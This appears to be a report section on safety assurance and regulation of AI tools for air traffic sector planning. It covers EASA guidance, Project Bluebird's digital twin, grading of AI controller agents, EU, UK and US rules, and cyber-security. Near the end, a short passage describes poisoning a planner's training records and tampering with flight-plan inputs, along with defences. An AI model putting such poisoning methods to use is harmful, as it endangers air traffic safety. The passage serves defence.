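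Ordinary software assurance does not transfer well to neural networks. Testers normally measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, but every neuron in a network takes some part in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing. EASA's guidance therefore adds a cycle of requirements and tests for the data and training within the usual cycle for the whole system. The developer must also show that the model behaves the same on the operational computer as it did where it was trained.

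In SMARTS, this would apply to the clustering of traffic flows. The integer program and the path search need only conventional assurance, which is an advantage of keeping the learned parts small.

#### Operating conditions and coverage

The provider first has to state the conditions under which the model may be used. For a workload model, the statement would list the sectors, traffic levels, aircraft types, weather, forecast horizon and staffing assumptions, such as that all controllers are fully qualified.

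The training data then have to cover those conditions. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), which is about a digital twin of UK airspace, describes one method suggested in EASA's guidance, dividing the range of each feature into bands and checking that the data fill the resulting cells. Gianazza's workload model has six inputs, so three bands per input make 729 cells, and he had about 140,000 training examples. The sector predictor described earlier has 23 features, so three bands per feature make 94 billion cells, and its 65,000 samples could fill fewer than one in a million of them.

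Most of those 94 billion cells describe traffic that cannot occur, so the comparison exaggerates the difficulty of covering 23 inputs. Keane and colleagues suggest clustering the data and drawing a boundary around each cluster instead. Still, a provider that must defend its coverage to a regulator has good reason to prefer six inputs to 23.

#### Data quality when labels are missing

Guidance on data quality assumes that there is a correct label to check. A workload model trained on past sector splits has no such label, and better record-keeping will not supply one. The provider should therefore claim only what it can show, which is that the model predicts whether supervisors would have split a sector. The provider also needs separate evidence that this prediction is a safe guide to workload, such as controllers' ratings from simulated overloads that were not used to train the model.

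A second source of data can correct some errors. Keane and colleagues found that their records often labelled the instruction "descend when ready" as "descend now". Checking radio recordings for millions of flights would have taken too long, so they used radar to measure how long each pilot waited before descending, and relabelled the instructions to match. A centre could similarly use its rosters to find evenings when no second team was available, and remove the sectors merged on those evenings from its "low workload" examples.

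#### Robustness

Robustness tests check whether small changes in the input cause large changes in the output. To test a sector-planning tool, an engineer could run it 1,000 times, each time shifting every flight's entry time by a random amount of up to five minutes, and record how often the proposal changes. A change may be acceptable, because two configurations can be almost equally good, but it is a fault if one of them overloads a team or if the display presents a near tie as a clear recommendation.

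Results should be reported separately for each sector and type of traffic, because a good average can hide poor results in one of them. Keane and colleagues likewise plan to divide their claims about flight prediction by manoeuvre and aircraft type, since a model can do well on average but badly with one common aircraft.

### Monitoring, retraining and fallback

A provider needs a long period of service experience to support the safety claims it would like to make. A centre that makes 24 changes a day makes 8,760 a year. If none of them causes a serious overload, the provider can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 2,900 changes. To support a claim of one in a million, the centre would need more than 300 years without a serious overload.

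Monitoring therefore has to follow things that go wrong more often:

- the gap between forecast and actual occupancy in each sector;
- the number of late handovers after each change;
- the share of traffic outside the stated operating conditions;
- the number of proposals the checker refuses, and why.

The software should stop making proposals when the traffic leaves its operating conditions or the data are too old. Project Bluebird's digital twin would have a similar safeguard, an alert that could tell AI agents when to stop relying on its predictions. When the software stops, the fallback for a sector planner is the last agreed schedule, worked by people who have practised without the tool.

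Retraining creates a new model, even if the screen looks the same. The new model could raise average accuracy from 82% to 84% but do worse in the two sectors that overload most often. Each version therefore needs the full set of tests, including every past case that caused trouble. The new version can run alongside the old one for some weeks, with its proposals hidden from supervisors, before replacing it. Regulators currently prefer models that stay fixed in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed, from AI that is still learning, and that its first aircraft approvals will be for learned AI. A tool that adjusted its weights after every override would be much harder to approve, which seems right given the flaws in override logs.

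### Project Bluebird's digital twin

Much of the evidence described so far has to come from simulation, so the simulator needs its own assurance argument. The most developed example comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The project has built a digital twin of the London centre's en route airspace from 19,500 to 66,000 feet. This virtual copy can take in data from the real system and predict what happens next, and it draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016.

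Keane and colleagues set out an assurance case for it. The top claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, which at present are training and testing AI agents that control traffic. Airspace redesign is among the possible later uses. They split the argument into a chain:

1. The processed data match the real world.
2. The twin's replay of past flights matches the data.
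3. The twin's predictions match the replay.
4. AI agents that rely on the twin are accurate and realistic enough too.

The chain helps engineers locate errors. If a predicted flight ends up in the wrong place, they can first replay it. If the error also appears in the replay, it came from the data or the virtual airspace rather than the predictor.

The standard industry model predicts a single path for a given type of aircraft and climb or descent. Real aircraft differ in weight, speed and how quickly their pilots respond, so Bluebird's predictor adds learned corrections to thrust, drag and airspeed and produces a spread of paths. To pass the first set of tests, its average prediction must be more accurate than the industry model's, both over one six-second radar update and from one instruction to the next. A second set of tests compares the spread of predicted paths with the spread of real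 flights.

The twin's documented gaps matter more for sector design than for its current use. The twin does not yet support holding patterns, which are common when storms close routes. It also simplifies the busy airspace around London's airports, where many climbing and descending flights enter the sectors above. The prediction tests cover seconds or minutes, but a sector planner looks hours ahead, and over that period late departures may cause most of the error.

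Replayed flights contain the instructions of controllers who worked the old sectors. If a boundary moves, a controller might climb an aircraft earlier or turn it the other way, so a digital twin that reproduces the past perfectly can still be wrong about a sector that nobody has worked. A partial test would be to take days when a centre opened a new or unusual sector, give the twin only the earlier data, and compare its predicted occupancy and handovers with what happened.

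Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the twin. They present the assurance case as an outline of the evidence they still need, and it covers accuracy and realism but not safety. Their method transfers well to sector design, but their conclusion would not, even if the case were complete, because how accurate the twin must be depends on its use.

The twin can also use large language models to write rare traffic scenarios from a prompt. In the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 met every benchmark for conflict-free traffic after the program reported its errors back to it. Controllers need to judge the results of more complicated requests. The generated scenarios could supply the overloads that real records lack, though each new model would need its own tests.

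### Testing AI agents like trainee controllers

Bluebird has also tested AI agents with the assessment NATS uses for trainee controllers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe adapting the practical part of a five-month basic course, whose content follows UK licensing law. Over a year, they held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide what to include. The assessment covers safety, controlling, planning and coordination, but leaves out radio communication and human factors.

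Agents can practise on about 30 exercises. The test uses three other 30-minute exercises, which the developers keep hidden from the agents. An instructor watches each run and writes a report, and a certified assessor then gives an overall grade for each skill. An agent must be graded satisfactory in every skill.

The researchers first checked the simulator against the training college's own by replaying trainees' instructions and comparing where each aircraft went. Instructors had suggested that errors under 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet were unlikely to change the conflicts in an exercise. In the three test exercises, 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of aircraft stayed within those limits, and the researchers examined the rest by hand. This is a good model for any simulator test because the people who wrote the exercises chose the threshold for a particular use.

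At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents, to test whether instructors agreed. The average correlation between instructors was 0.59, far above chance, and they agreed as closely on the agents' runs as on the trainees'. At that level of agreement, one instructor's grade is fairly noisy, but the average of seven would be quite reliable.

The project tested two agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. Falcon plans each aircraft's path with CMA-ES, the search method AI4REALNET has used for sectors.

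| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

These were early prototypes, and the written reports clearly helped the developers improve Hawk. The most interesting result for sector design is that Falcon failed on safety even though it never let aircraft get too close together. Controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly, and Falcon did not do this in several situations. The assessor's comments on Hawk describe six similar failures and one unsafe instruction, again with no loss of separation, so a test that counted only losses of separation would have passed both.

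A sector plan can have the same weakness. It may produce no overload in 20 simulated hours and still leave no room for a late handover or a broken radio. Assessors should therefore grade how much room a plan leaves as well as how it turned out. The use of hidden exercises, written reports and a check on agreement between assessors would transfer to sector planning, but the agents' grades would not, because the agents worked inside a fixed sector and never designed one. Supervisors and airspace designers would need to write and mark new exercises for a sector planner, and there is no licensing course to copy them from.

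### European rules in late 2026

In the EU, safety assurance starts with Regulation 2017/373, which applies to a sector planner whether or not it contains AI. An air traffic service provider must notify its authority of a planned change to its functional system (its people, procedures and equipment). It must then identify the hazards, set safety criteria, assess the risks and make a complete, documented and valid argument that the service will meet and continue to meet those criteria. The assessment includes the transition into service, planned degraded modes and what the provider will monitor afterwards. The criteria can be levels of risk or other measures that relate to risk, so a provider could use workload or late handovers if it can justify their link to risk.

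The authority decides whether to review the safety argument for a change based on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. A provider's first AI sector planner would probably qualify for review on unfamiliarity alone. If the authority reviews the change, the provider has to wait for its approval.

Introducing the planner or a retrained model is clearly a change of this kind, though a provider can agree a standard procedure with its authority for routine updates. Opening an approved configuration is ordinary use of the system, but opening a sector drawn the same morning is harder to classify. The provider could argue that the approved drawing rules cover it, but the authority would then have to accept an argument about every layout those rules allow. Otherwise each new sector needs its own assessment, which can't be completed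 in a few hours.

#### EASA's levels and proposals

EASA classifies AI systems by their relationship with the person using them. Level 0 systems analyse information without any link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems decide or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention. An AI planner fits Level 1 if a supervisor must accept each of its proposals. If it split sectors itself while the supervisor watched, it would move to Level 2.

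EASA's work on AI has not yet produced binding rules for air traffic services. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, describing it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and applies to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September. Nor had it published a second proposal, meant to adapt the general framework to each part of aviation, which Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* had reported was due in 2026.

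Guidance on AI has developed faster than the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 AI. A developer of a deep Q-network for sector design therefore has draft guidance but few requirements to certify against.

#### The machine-learning standard

The European body EUROCAE and the American SAE International are jointly writing an industry standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a report on reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

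The draft's first edition will cover only two of the less critical assurance levels, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers. EASA wants it to apply to air traffic systems as well as aircraft. The FAA complains that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to how the finished model performs. This complaint has some force for a sector planner, because a developer could follow every step of a careful process and still train the model on the wrong label.

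#### The AI Act

The high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act will reach an AI sector planner through aviation rules rather than directly. Most of the Act's provisions do not apply to systems covered by the transport laws in the second part of its Annex I. The Act amends those laws instead, and Article 108 does this for aviation. The European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components in air traffic management. These requirements include risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. NPA 2025-07 is the first draft of the aviation rules.

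The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but omits air traffic control. The grid tools described earlier could fall directly under the Act if they serve as safety components, but a similar tool for sector design would not.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, and AI in regulated products now has until 2 August 2028. A sector planner's deadline depends on the aviation rules, not on these dates. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment also changes the EU's basic aviation regulation, so providers should work from the consolidated text. The Commission can now limit the Act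 where a sector's own law has similar requirements for AI, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

| Instrument | Position in late 2026 | Effect on a sector planner |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373 | In force | Requires a safety assessment of the tool and later changes |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Indicates what EASA will probably require |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Proposed guidance | Adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 |
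| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | May offer an accepted way to show learning assurance |
| AI Act | In force, amended in July | Acts through aviation rules |

### Britain and the United States

The UK kept its own version of Regulation 2017/373 when it left the EU, so a British provider also has to make a safety argument for the change. The UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), recommends assurance cases for safety requirements. The CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* draws on EASA's early guidance, but it is for aircraft. Keane and colleagues built their case around EASA's guidance because they expect British guidance to stay close to it.

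The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its best-known case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising level to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how the company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be acceptable. They chose the function partly because a mistake would do little harm. The FAA wants evidence about the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

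That process is for equipment on aircraft. In air traffic control, the FAA assesses changes under its own safety management system, and a separate office inside the agency oversees the part that runs the service. This can work, but outsiders have less to inspect than when a provider has to convince a separate regulator. The dispute over SMART shows the problem, since the FAA expanded the tool without naming the benchmarks it had to meet. If the FAA had published a safety case, Congress would have had answers to much of what it asked.

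### Cyber-security and dependence on one supplier

An attacker could produce a bad sector plan without breaking the optimiser by changing its input. Deleting flight plans would hide an overload, while adding false ones would cause needless splits and use up the standby team. Both attacks would work as well on a conventional solver as on a neural network. Data poisoning is a slower attack that alters the training records. If someone changed a year of sector records so that one busy sector seemed to stay merged without trouble, the next version of the model would be trained to treat that sector as quiet.

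A new European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, sets security requirements for AI. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes its 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to retirement. The standard is for systems that use deep neural networks, so it would not cover the solver at the centre of SMARTS. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says that the British government will align its own code with the standard.

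EU Regulation 2023/203 requires aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect safety, and EASA lists it among the rules that its AI work may amend. EUROCAE is also preparing a report on the security of AI systems. The most useful precautions for a sector planner are fairly ordinary. The centre can compare the number of expected flights with a count from a neighbouring centre, keep signed copies of the training data, and run the checker on a separate computer to prevent an attacker who takes over the proposer from also changing the workload limits.

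Relying on one supplier can undo this separation even without an attack. If one company supplies the forecast, the proposals, the checker and the display, the same mistaken assumption can pass through all four. A faulty update could also reach several centres on the same night, when none of them has room to take traffic from the others. Air traffic service providers can stagger updates, and either buy the checker from another company or build it themselves.

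Leaving a supplier can be as hard as supervising one, because after several years the company may hold the sector catalogue, the override log, the tuned weights and much of the evidence in the safety case. The FAA's contract for SMART runs for 12 years. Under Regulation 2017/373, a European provider stays responsible for work it contracts out and must ensure that its authority can inspect the contractor. A provider's contract with its supplier should therefore give the provider its data in a format that other software can read, advance notice of each new version with the right to refuse it, and access to test results. The provider should also run the centre without the tool from time to time, including on busy days, to check that the fallback works in heavy traffic.
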